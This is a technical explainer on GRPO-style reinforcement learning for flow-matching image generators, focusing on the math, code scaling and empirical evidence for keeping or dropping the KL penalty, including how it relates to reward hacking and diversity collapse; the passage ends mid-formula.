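# Keeping or dropping the KL penalty when flow-matching image generators are trained with group-relative reinforcement learning

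## How does group-relative reinforcement learning train an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. It first learns from a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model usually makes plausible pictures but follows instructions less reliably. For example, it may draw three giraffes when the prompt asks for four. Developers therefore often add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes images, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), borrowed from language-model training. The generator makes several images for one prompt, and each image is judged only by how its score compares with those of the others in its group.

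Two papers brought GRPO to flow-matching models, now the dominant kind of image generator. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with public weights, from 63% to 95% on a test of whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and place. Its training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, called the KL term after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same procedure to images and video, but without the KL term.

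### From noise to image

The generators in question use a version of flow matching called rectified flow. Take a training image x_0 and an array of pure random noise x_1 of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

The mixture x_t is the clean image x_0 at t = 0 and pure noise x_1 at t = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line with constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network takes x_t, t and the prompt as input and learns to predict this velocity by minimising the squared error. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same x_t, so the best prediction is an average over those pairs. Generation therefore takes many small steps, with a new prediction at each, instead of one large step.

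To make an image, the sampler draws random noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0, in 40 steps by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v·dt. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture.

Reinforcement learning tries variations and then raises the probability of the ones that turned out well. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) showed how to treat image generation as a chain of decisions: each step starts from the current noisy picture and the prompt, the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. That work used diffusion models, an older family whose usual samplers add some noise at every step. Liu and colleagues give two reasons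 why a deterministic flow sampler fits this scheme badly. Its only source of variation is the starting noise, and the probability of a step, which the training formula uses, takes a lot of computation because it requires estimating how the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points.

### Adding noise to every step

Both papers solve this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise throughout generation. For a step of size h, the Flow-GRPO version reads:

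x_next = x_t − h·[ v + (σ_t² / 2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v) ] + σ_t·√h·z

Here v is the network's predicted velocity, z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, and σ_t sets the strength of that noise. Without the middle term, which contains σ_t², the added noise would leave the picture noisier than it should be at that time. The middle term pushes the picture towards more probable ones just enough to compensate. In the limit of small steps, the noisy pictures at every time t then have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler, although each path is now random. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not tell the two samplers' images apart by eye.

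Once x_t is given, everything on the right-hand side except z is settled. The next picture therefore follows a Gaussian distribution. Its mean, μ, depends on the network's prediction, while its variance, σ_t²·h, comes from the schedule and stays the same whatever the network learns. The log-probability of a step is then simple to write down:

log p(x_next) = −‖x_next − μ‖² / (2σ_t²·h) + constant

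Making a step more likely means moving the mean towards the place where the sample happened to land.

Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), so the noise is strongest early in sampling and fades as the image clears. With a = 0.1, the model explored little and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, raising it to 1.0 gave no further gain, and much higher values ruined the images and brought the reward to zero. Liu and colleagues also cut sampling during training from 40 steps to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images look visibly worse, with drifting colours and blurred detail, but GRPO only requires telling which images in a group are better than the others. Both teams return to the deterministic sampler to generate images for evaluation.

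### One update

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a language model on mathematics problems. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of the group.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes". Training begins by setting aside a copy of the current model, the old policy, which generates the group and records every intermediate picture on the way. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24; four are enough to show the arithmetic. For counting prompts its reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects found and N_ref the number requested. Let the four images contain four, four, three and one giraffes. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.306, and each image's advantage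 is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

| Image | Giraffes | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

Image 3, with one giraffe missing, has an advantage of zero because its reward equals the group's average, so it is neither reinforced nor discouraged. In a group with a lower average reward, the same image would have a positive advantage.

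Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how large the differences between rewards were. If the four rewards had been 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76, the last image would have received an advantage of +1.73, more than twice the advantage image 1 receives for being correct. The outputs of a learned scorer always differ a little, so a meaningless difference can affect the model's update as much as a real one.

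The algorithm assigns each image's advantage to every step that produced the image. All ten steps behind image 1 get +0.82, whether or not they affected the number of giraffes. For each step, the algorithm computes a probability ratio, r, which is the probability that the model being trained gives to the recorded step divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, so r exceeds 1 exactly when the new mean is closer to the recorded picture than the old mean was. At the start of the update, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1.

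The quantity that training maximises, averaged over all steps and images, is:

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL(current model ‖ base model)

A is the advantage. The first part rewards the model for raising the probability of steps with positive advantage and lowering that of steps with negative advantage, up to a limit. This limit is called clipping. With ε = 0.2, once the model makes a step of image 1 more than 1.2 times as probable as it was under the old policy, raising its probability further brings no extra reward. For image 4, the gain stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. If an update makes a step with positive advantage less probable, the minimum in the formula keeps the full incentive to raise its probability again. Image training has used much tighter limits than 0.2. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which stops the gain once a ratio leaves the range from 0.9999 to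 1.0001. Even with such tight limits, clipping does not always behave as intended in flow models.

The second part of the objective is the KL term. Because each step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, this term reduces to a squared distance between the current and base models' predictions for the same noisy image. Flow-GRPO sets the term's weight, β, to 0.04 for the object and text tasks and 0.01 for the human-preference task. DanceGRPO's objective has only the first part.

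### Two different comparisons

Clipping and the KL term both discourage change, but they measure it from different starting points. Clipping compares the current model with the old policy, which is only one batch old. The KL term compares it with the base model, which in Flow-GRPO remains fixed during reinforcement learning. A model can stay within the clipping limit in every one of a thousand updates and still end up far from the base model, because the old policy is updated too. When β is zero, the objective doesn't involve the base model.

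The original algorithm, from *DeepSeekMath*, refreshes the old policy before every batch but resets the reference model only at the start of a new round of training. In the paper's main experiment, the model was updated only once per batch, so the ratio was still 1 when the update was computed. Clipping therefore had no effect, and the KL term was the only active restraint.

The literature does not always distinguish the old policy from the reference model. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) puts the reference model in the denominator of the clipping ratio, where Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both put the old policy. This looks like a notation error, but a reader who took it literally would conclude that clipping already keeps the model close to its starting point, and that dropping the KL term therefore loses very little.

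### What the rewards measure

Three training rewards recur in most of the experiments on this question. The first checks whether the objects in an image match the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a test with 553 short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, a count, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and its boxes give their number and position. To check a colour, the program cuts the object out, puts it on a grey background and passes it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The test marks each image right or wrong. Its results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Flow-GRPO trains on new prompts made from the same templates and gives partial credit, as in the giraffe example.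 The reward has no component for beauty or realism, so an ugly giraffe still counts if the detector recognises it.

The second reward checks spelling. Each prompt asks for a sign with specific text, and optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the text in the generated image. To compute the reward, divide the number of single-character edits needed to correct that text by the length of the requested text, then subtract the result from 1. The minimum reward is zero. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75.

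The third, PickScore, predicts human preference. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) ran a web application where people typed prompts and chose between two generated images, then trained a version of CLIP on more than half a million of these choices. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing, since ties earn half a point. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often picks a prettier image than plain CLIP does, sometimes one that follows the prompt less faithfully.

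All three only approximate what people want from a picture, so optimising them can lead to reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while image quality, diversity or fit to the prompt falls. Black and colleagues, for example, trained a diffusion model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. The generator learned to write the requested number on the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles beneath the lettering "sixx ttutttas", and it scored well because the vision-language model's description relied on the lettering for the number.

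A loss of diversity can be harder to spot because each image may look fine on its own. In diversity collapse, different random seeds for the same prompt start to produce nearly identical images, which is noticeable only when several are compared.

### Checking with scores the model did not train on

To detect reward hacking, researchers also score the images with held-out metrics, which are not used in the reward. Liu and colleagues use four and compute them on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks.

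The Aesthetic Score is a small predictor on top of CLIP. According to Black and colleagues, it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. *ReNO* (2024), a paper on improving images by adjusting their starting noise, points out that the predictor does not take the prompt as input. An attractive image that doesn't match the prompt is therefore not penalized. DeQA, introduced by You, Cai and colleagues in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025), is a language model with image input that rates technical quality from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). It responds to distortion, damaged texture and similar low-level faults.

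The other two are preference models. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained its model on about 137,000 comparisons by annotators, who rated the images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), is a vision-language model trained on roughly 236,000 judgements of images and videos. It can score one image or compare two. When the training reward is an object or text check, PickScore can serve as a fifth held-out metric. The base model's scores in the table indicate the scale of each metric, and these scales are not comparable.

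| Metric | What it judges | Uses the prompt? | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | No | 5.39 |
| DeQA | Technical image quality | No | 4.07 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | Yes | 0.87 |
| UnifiedReward | Human preference | Yes | 3.33 |
| PickScore | Human preference | Yes | 22.34 |

PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward all model human preference, so ImageReward and UnifiedReward are a less independent check when the training reward is PickScore than when it is an object detector.

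These metrics also miss many faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often scorers preferred the clean image in 202 pairs, counting a tie as half. The other image in each pair had a structural fault of the kind that reinforcement learning tends to produce, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. ImageReward scored 0.68 and UnifiedReward 0.65, with ties on 92 of the pairs. DeQA scored 0.51, which is about chance, and the Aesthetic Score, at 0.42, preferred the faulty image more often than the clean one. So although a sharp fall in these metrics is good evidence that training has damaged the images, steady scores are much weaker evidence that it hasn't. These faults can be detected automatically, since a vision-language model that Hong and colleagues prompted specifically to look for them scored 0.80.

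## What does the KL term compute, and what does it hold in place?

The KL term can be computed exactly as the squared distance between the current and base models' predictions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. Because of this weight, the same change in the network's output increases the penalty far more near the end of generation than near the beginning.

### From two Gaussians to two velocities

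The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log p − log q over samples drawn from p. Here p is the current model's distribution for the next picture, with mean μ, and q is the base model's, with mean μ_ref. Both are Gaussians with variance σ_t²·h, where h is the step size and σ_t the noise level. The constants in the two log-probabilities cancel, which leaves:

KL = average of [ ‖x_next − μ_ref‖² − ‖x_next − μ‖² ] / (2σ_t²·h)

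The samples have mean μ, so their average squared distance from μ_ref exceeds their average squared distance from μ by ‖μ − μ_ref‖². The KL divergence is therefore ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²·h).

The means in turn depend on the predicted velocities. Collecting the terms of Flow-GRPO's sampling step gives:

μ = (1 − h·σ_t²/2t)·x_t − h·(1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/2t)·v

Both models start from the same x_t, so the part with x_t drops out of the difference, and only the velocities v and v_ref remain:

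KL = w_t·‖v − v_ref‖², with w_t = (h/2)·( 1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/2t )²

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *AlphaGRPO* for a model that writes out its reasoning before it draws. For the text, GRPO has to estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens, but the image steps need no estimate. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-DPPO* that because the Gaussians have fixed variance, the divergence of each step can be calculated exactly from the two means. It is also symmetric, so swapping the current model and the base model gives the same value at any given noisy picture.

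### Much stricter near the finished image

With Flow-GRPO's noise level, σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), both terms inside the bracket are proportional to √((1 − t)/t), and the weight simplifies to:

w_t = (h/2)·(a/2 + 1/a)²·(1 − t)/t

With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps (h = 0.1), this is about 0.158·(1 − t)/t.

| Time t | Noise added in the step (σ_t·√h) | Weight w_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, near pure noise | 0.66 | 0.018 |
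| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, near the finished image | 0.07 | 1.42 |

The same change in velocity produces a KL divergence 81 times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. The KL divergence measures how easily an observer could tell from the next picture which of the two models had produced it. A given change in velocity moves the mean by the same distance at both times, but the added noise is nine times larger at t = 0.9 and hides the shift much better. For a fixed shift, the divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, which gives the factor of 81.

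Early steps largely settle the layout of an image, and late steps fill in texture and edges. So the penalty leaves the model fairly free to learn new layouts but keeps the last steps close to what the base model would do. Textures can still change, because the penalty compares the two models' predictions on whatever noisy image the trained model has reached, however odd. If training steers the early steps towards an unusual composition, and the base model would finish it in much the same way as the trained model, the late steps incur almost no penalty.

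The steep slope comes from Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and isn't a general property of the KL divergence. DanceGRPO's sampler keeps the noise level constant. Putting a constant level of 0.3 into the general formula gives weights of 0.56, 0.61 and 1.10 at the three times in the table, so the late steps would carry only about twice the weight of the early ones.

Dividing by a small variance also magnifies numerical errors. In the notes to their code, Liu and colleagues report that the log-probabilities computed during sampling and during training disagree more at low-noise steps than at high-noise ones. A fixed-size error in the predicted mean would have that effect.

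### What β = 0.04 means in the code

Stable Diffusion 3.5 works on a compressed array, the latent, which a separate decoder turns into the image. For a 512 × 512 image, the latent holds 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. The formula above sums the squared differences across the whole latent, but Flow-GRPO's released code averages them, so the penalty is 65,536 times smaller than the formula implies.

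β = 0.04 still matters when the squared differences are averaged over the latent's dimensions, because the code scales down the reward part of the objective by the same factor. *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), from the training library verl-omni, averages the log-probability over those dimensions too. Its comments describe the sampler as a modified version of Flow-GRPO's. At the start of an update, the gradient of the reward part is proportional to the advantage times the gradient of that log-probability, so averaging shrinks both parts equally and β still sets the weight of divergence relative to advantage. Code that averaged the log-probability but summed the squared differences would make the penalty 65,536 times stronger at the same β.

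Averaging still affects how to read published numbers. An averaged KL of 0.001 corresponds to a divergence of about 66 for the whole latent. Averaging also changes the probability ratio, so the r in the code is the 65,536th root of the true ratio. A clipping limit of 1.0001 therefore allows a true ratio of up to about 700, which helps explain how the model can still learn under such tight-looking limits.

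Code can also depart from the formula in how it handles the step size h. For Flow-GRPO sampling, verl-omni returns σ_t as the standard deviation, without the factor √h that scales the noise. A training loop that puts this value into the KL formula gets h times the true divergence. With ten equal steps, that is a tenth of the true value, so β = 0.04 acts like 0.004. verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard*, the library's documentation of a modified clipping method, does include √h in the denominator when it compares the current model with the old policy. For another sampler, CPS, the scheduler omits the variance from the log-probability. The same β may therefore give penalties of different strengths in two codebases, or even with two samplers in one codebase.

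### What the penalty aims for

Set aside sampling steps for a moment and suppose that training could choose any distribution p over finished images. Its goal is to maximise the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution p_base. The best choice is

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the objective. For any p, average reward minus penalty equals β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the unique optimum.

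In this optimum, each image's probability is proportional to its base probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the base model's images for some prompt fail the object check 50% of the time, pass it with rich detail 30% of the time, and pass it but look plain 20% of the time. A failure earns 0 and a pass earns 1. At β = 0.25, the factor for a pass is e⁴, about 55, so the optimum contains about 2% failures, 59% detailed passes and 39% plain passes. Detailed and plain passes keep their ratio of 3 to 2, although both earn the same reward.

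| Failed / detailed / plain | Average reward | KL from base | Reward − 0.25·KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (base model) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 / 59 / 39 (optimum) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.831 |
| 0 / 60 / 40 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.827 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.699 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.598 |

Without the penalty, the last three rows tie at 1.00. Any mix of passing images scores the same, including a single plain image repeated for every seed. KL-free training may still produce a good mix, but its objective doesn't reward one over another, so the result depends on the starting point, the random samples and the optimiser.

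Small scoring differences can also break an exact tie in reward. Suppose the detector is slightly less sure of objects in detailed scenes and gives them 0.95 instead of 1. Maximizing the reward alone would now produce only plain images. With the penalty at β = 0.25, the ratio of detailed to plain images among those that pass only moves from 60:40 to about 55:45. At β = 0.04 it becomes roughly 30:70, so a weaker penalty lets a small and meaningless difference in reward dominate.

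The same arithmetic applies to reward hacking. In Black and colleagues' experiment, a generator wrote the number of turtles instead of drawing them. If the base model drew the right number of turtles 2,000 times as often as it wrote the number, the written number would become the more common output at the optimum once its reward exceeded that of a correct drawing by β·log 2000, or 7.6·β. That threshold is 0.30 at β = 0.04 and 0.08 at β = 0.01. The penalty protects well against an exploit that scores no better than a correct drawing. Against one that scores clearly better, the protection depends on how rare the exploit was in the base model, and the threshold grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

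This matters more for a preference model than for an object check. An object check gives pass-or-fail rewards, so very many different images tie, and the penalty determines how likely each is relative to the others. A preference model rarely gives two images the same score, so the optimum always leans towards the images it rates highest, and β determines how far.

The penalty preserves the base model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. If the base model drew plain images more often than detailed ones, the optimum would keep that ratio. A kind of image that the base model never produces has probability zero in the optimum, whatever its reward.

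### Where training departs from this optimum

Flow-GRPO can't use the probability of a finished image, so it penalises the divergence between the current model and the reference model at each step. Ping and colleagues write the general goal as the reward minus β times the sum of these divergences over all steps. For a given starting noise, that sum, averaged over the current model's paths, equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole paths from noise to image. This is at least as large as the divergence between their distributions over finished images, because two models can reach the same images by different paths. Some of the penalty can therefore fall on changes that don't affect the finished images.

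The starting noise causes a more serious discrepancy, which Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Adjoint Matching*. Training can change what the model does with a given starting noise, but not how often each starting noise occurs. The optimum above therefore applies separately to each starting noise, and the overall distribution of images differs from p* if the finished image still depends on its starting noise.

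An extreme example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the base model makes a detailed passing image 90% of the time from half of all starting noises, a plain passing image 10% of the time from the other half, and failing images otherwise. Detailed passes then outnumber plain ones by 9 to 1, and p* would keep that ratio. But at β = 0.25, the optimum for each starting noise has a pass rate of 99.8% in the first half and 86% in the second. Detailed passes now make up 50% of all images and plain passes 43%, so the ratio falls below 1.2 to 1 even though the penalty is in force throughout.

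*Adjoint Matching* proposes adding enough noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. For rectified flow, its recommended noise schedule has the same form as Flow-GRPO's, but with a = √2, about twice Flow-GRPO's 0.7. In continuous time, even a = 0.7 would erase the starting noise, because σ_t becomes infinite at t = 1. Real samplers take finite steps and have to avoid this infinity, which verl-omni does by using the second time value in the denominator of σ_t for the first step. For a one-pixel "image" whose value follows a standard Gaussian, ten equal steps with this change at a = 0.7 leave a correlation of about 0.3 between the starting noise and the result. At a = √2, the correlation is close to zero. Real images are not Gaussian pixels, so these figures only indicate that some dependence on the starting noise may remain at Flow-GRPO's settings.

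Normalising the advantages also changes the optimum, because dividing the rewards by their group's standard deviation has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by that standard deviation. For the four giraffe images, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.306, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.012 on the original scale. For the group with rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76, it acts like 0.0002. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts where the images hardly differ in score. If all images in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and only the KL term moves the model, pulling it back towards the base.

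With a pass-or-fail reward and large groups, this normalisation would remove the last 2% of failures in the earlier example. The standard deviation shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, so the push towards passing keeps growing and outweighs the penalty. The 3-to-2 ratio among passing images stays the same, because the normalisation also treats them all equally.

Flow-GRPO's loss also leaves out part of a step's effect on the penalty. An early step can lead to noisy pictures on which the two models later disagree strongly. The sum that Ping and colleagues describe includes this later disagreement in the early step's penalty. Flow-GRPO treats the recorded pictures as fixed and only reduces the disagreement at each of them.

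Training stops long before it reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. At β = 0.04, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an image's probability at that optimum by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. No realistic run separates images that sharply, and clipping slows each update further. The optimum would permit almost any gain in reward, so it can't explain why a penalty this weak would restrain a real model. A more plausible explanation is that gradient updates change a large network in many ways at once, and most of these changes don't increase the reward. The penalty opposes all of them, but the reward counteracts it only for the useful ones.

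The KL term keeps the model's velocity close to the base model's on the noisy pictures that come up in training, most firmly at the low-noise steps. Ping and colleagues say it is meant to discourage reward hacking and reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities from pretraining that the new task doesn't exercise. The term protects against forgetting indirectly. A run that trains only on counting prompts never evaluates the penalty on a watercolour landscape, so landscapes benefit only to the extent that keeping the network's outputs stable on one kind of prompt also keeps them stable on others.

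### The cost of computing it

The penalty requires the base model's prediction at every recorded step that training uses. In its design for Flow-GRPO, the open-source reinforcement learning library verl computes these predictions in a separate stage. The base model receives the recorded noisy images, the times and the prompt embeddings, and returns its means, which the update compares with the current model's. This stage needs no gradients for the base model, and several updates on the same batch can reuse its results.

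The KL term adds roughly 25% to the computation for each recorded step. Without it, a step needs one forward pass to generate the picture, then a forward and a backward pass to learn from it. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes' worth of work. The KL term adds one more forward pass, through the base model. The percentage increase in total training time is smaller if the scorer is slow. Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant that Liu and colleagues released later, needs fewer base-model passes because it trains on only one or two steps per image.

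The memory the KL term needs depends on how training changes the network. If training updates all the weights, a separate copy of the original weights has to be kept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has about 2.5 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the copy takes about 5 gigabytes. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion, so its copy takes 24 gigabytes. The copy can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card, but then it has to be moved back and forth.

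Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids storing a second copy of the full weights. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix and a rank of 32, the addition has about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of 2.4 million. Switching the additions off restores the base model exactly, so one set of large weights is enough for both predictions, although the base model's prediction still requires an extra forward pass.

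With β = 0 even that pass is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone adapting their code to a new generator start with β = 0 to check whether the reward rises at all. If it doesn't, the KL term can't be the cause. The extra computation is separate from any slowdown in learning, in which the penalty increases the number of updates the model needs to reach the same reward.

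## Who keeps the KL term, who drops it, and why?

Researchers disagreed about the KL term before anyone applied GRPO to images. In 2023, two groups independently worked out how to train a text-to-image diffusion model with reinforcement learning, one with a KL penalty and one without.

### DPOK and DDPO

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) penalised divergence from the pretrained model in *DPOK* because they expected a model trained only on a learned reward to overfit to that reward and lose some of the skill it gained in pretraining. *DPOK* applies the penalty at each sampling step, as Flow-GRPO later did.

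Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without it on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", using ImageReward as the training reward. With the penalty, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, which was not part of the reward. Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This evidence is weak because it comes from one prompt and 50 images per model. They also trained a model on 183 DrawBench prompts, which raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58 and barely changed the Aesthetic Score, from 5.31 to 5.35. But they compared that model only with the base model, so the result can't show whether the penalty kept the images attractive.

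Black and colleagues used no KL term in their method, DDPO. They knew the risk, because their own generator had written numbers above its turtles. But they cited research on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which suggested that a KL penalty might achieve no more than stopping training early. So they took their example pictures from the last checkpoint they could find before the images began to deteriorate.

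Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with DPOK's published scores on four prompts, again using ImageReward as the reward. After 20,000 scored images, DDPO scored higher on both ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score. For "four wolves in the park", however, the Aesthetic Score had started to fall by 25,000 images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Black and colleagues mostly used their own training settings. They also trained one model on all four prompts, while Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each. If DDPO's 20,000 images were spread evenly, each prompt got only 5,000, giving the model less opportunity to over-optimise for any one prompt.

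A longer run without the KL penalty went much worse. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DDPO to train a model on the Aesthetic Score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. After 250 rounds of 512 images (128,000 in all), the model ignored the prompts and produced similar images for every animal. This did not lower the reward, because the Aesthetic Score doesn't depend on the prompt. Black and colleagues had also used this reward with 45 common animals, but reported only a shift from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. Their runs were shorter, at around 50,000 images, and they had chosen the checkpoint by eye.

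Deng and colleagues' own method, PRDP, trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two images, and its objective includes a KL penalty. With β = 10, the trained model produced more attractive pictures that still showed the animal in the prompt. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in results. Deng and colleagues also argue that a reward model is accurate only on certain kinds of images and that the penalty keeps the generator close to them, a reason Fan and colleagues don't give.

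PRDP's β of 10 is not comparable with Flow-GRPO's 0.04. According to the formula for the optimum, with β = 10 an extra point on the Aesthetic Score would raise an image's probability by only about 10%, too little to change the style visibly. PRDP's code presumably averages log-probabilities over the latent, as Flow-GRPO's does. This averaging would make the effective penalty in PRDP's objective thousands of times weaker.

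DDPO's second problem has little to do with reward hacking. Its training reward fell when Deng and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 prompts, a drop they attribute to unstable training. On HPSv2, a learned human-preference score, DDPO ended at 0.246 on the training prompts, below the base model's 0.269, while PRDP reached 0.318.

### The split of May 2025

Xue and colleagues designed DanceGRPO partly to solve instability on large prompt sets. They describe both DDPO and DPOK as unstable beyond about 100 prompts, so in their view DPOK's KL term was not enough to prevent the instability. They rely instead on group-relative advantages and on starting all images in a group from the same noise.

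The paper discusses the KL term in two sentences. GRPO normally includes the term to prevent over-optimisation, but the paper reports "minimal performance differences" without it and therefore omits it by default. It gives no table or training curve to support this. Its ablations cover which sampling steps to train on, how much noise to add and how to select images from a larger pool, but none compares runs with and without a KL term.

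The claim by Xue and colleagues is hard to interpret without knowing which β they tried and what they mean by performance. A very small β would make almost no difference even if the term were useful. If performance means the training reward, their observation is compatible with the case for keeping the term. Liu and colleagues also found similar task scores with and without it, but reported that dropping it damaged image quality or diversity.

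The length of training may also matter. DanceGRPO's appendix shows how FLUX's images change over 300 iterations, each with four updates. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5,000 steps for Flow-GRPO's run on the object task. The two methods' steps are not strictly comparable, but a shorter run gives a model less time to drift from its starting point.

Xue and colleagues encountered reward hacking and addressed it without a KL penalty. In video generation, it appeared whenever the samples for one prompt started from different noise, which is one reason DanceGRPO starts all samples in a group from the same noise. With HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, images looked "oily", so they added a second reward for how well the image matches the prompt.

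Liu and colleagues keep the term to prevent reward hacking. They adjust β, the only GRPO setting they change between tasks, until the divergence from the base model stays small and nearly constant throughout training. In their experiments, a model with a well-chosen penalty eventually reached about the same reward as the KL-free model and preserved image quality. They conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping, contrary to the argument Black and colleagues relied on. They concede that training takes longer and that some prompts still show reward hacking.

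Flow-GRPO provides stronger evidence than DanceGRPO because Liu and colleagues ran all three tasks with and without the KL penalty and published the scores. That evidence is also narrower, since all of it comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with low-rank adaptation. For DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues trained four generators, two of them for video. The penalty could matter less on some of those, but DanceGRPO has no data to show it.

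### Later methods

In *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO*, it is at least clear whether the objective contains a KL term. Some later papers make this harder to establish.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise in only a few sampling steps and uses the deterministic sampler for the rest. The noisy steps form a window that moves from the start of generation towards the end as training proceeds. Only these steps have a Gaussian distribution, so only they enter the clipped objective and the KL term. The method section includes the KL weight β in the objective but gives no value for it.

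MixGRPO also defines the KL term in two ways. The general objective measures divergence from the reference model, while the loss formula measures it from the old policy, which is refreshed at every iteration. Li and colleagues say they take the definition from Flow-GRPO, so the discrepancy may be a notation error. If the loss formula is taken literally, however, the penalty is very different. Like clipping, it would limit only how far the model moves within one batch, and it would be zero at each batch's first update.

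A KL penalty measured against the old policy would hardly restrain a slow drift from the base model. Suppose every batch shifts the model's velocity prediction by the same small amount in the same direction. After 100 batches, the prediction is 100 times as far from the base model's as from the old policy's. The KL divergence grows with the square of this distance, so the divergence from the base model is 10,000 times the one the penalty measures.

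DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues' method, also has a parameter called β, but it is not a KL weight. The method generates finished images, scores them, adds fresh noise to them and trains the network with a flow-matching loss that favours the better images over the worse ones. In the ideal case, the new velocity is

v_new = v_old + (2/β)·Δ

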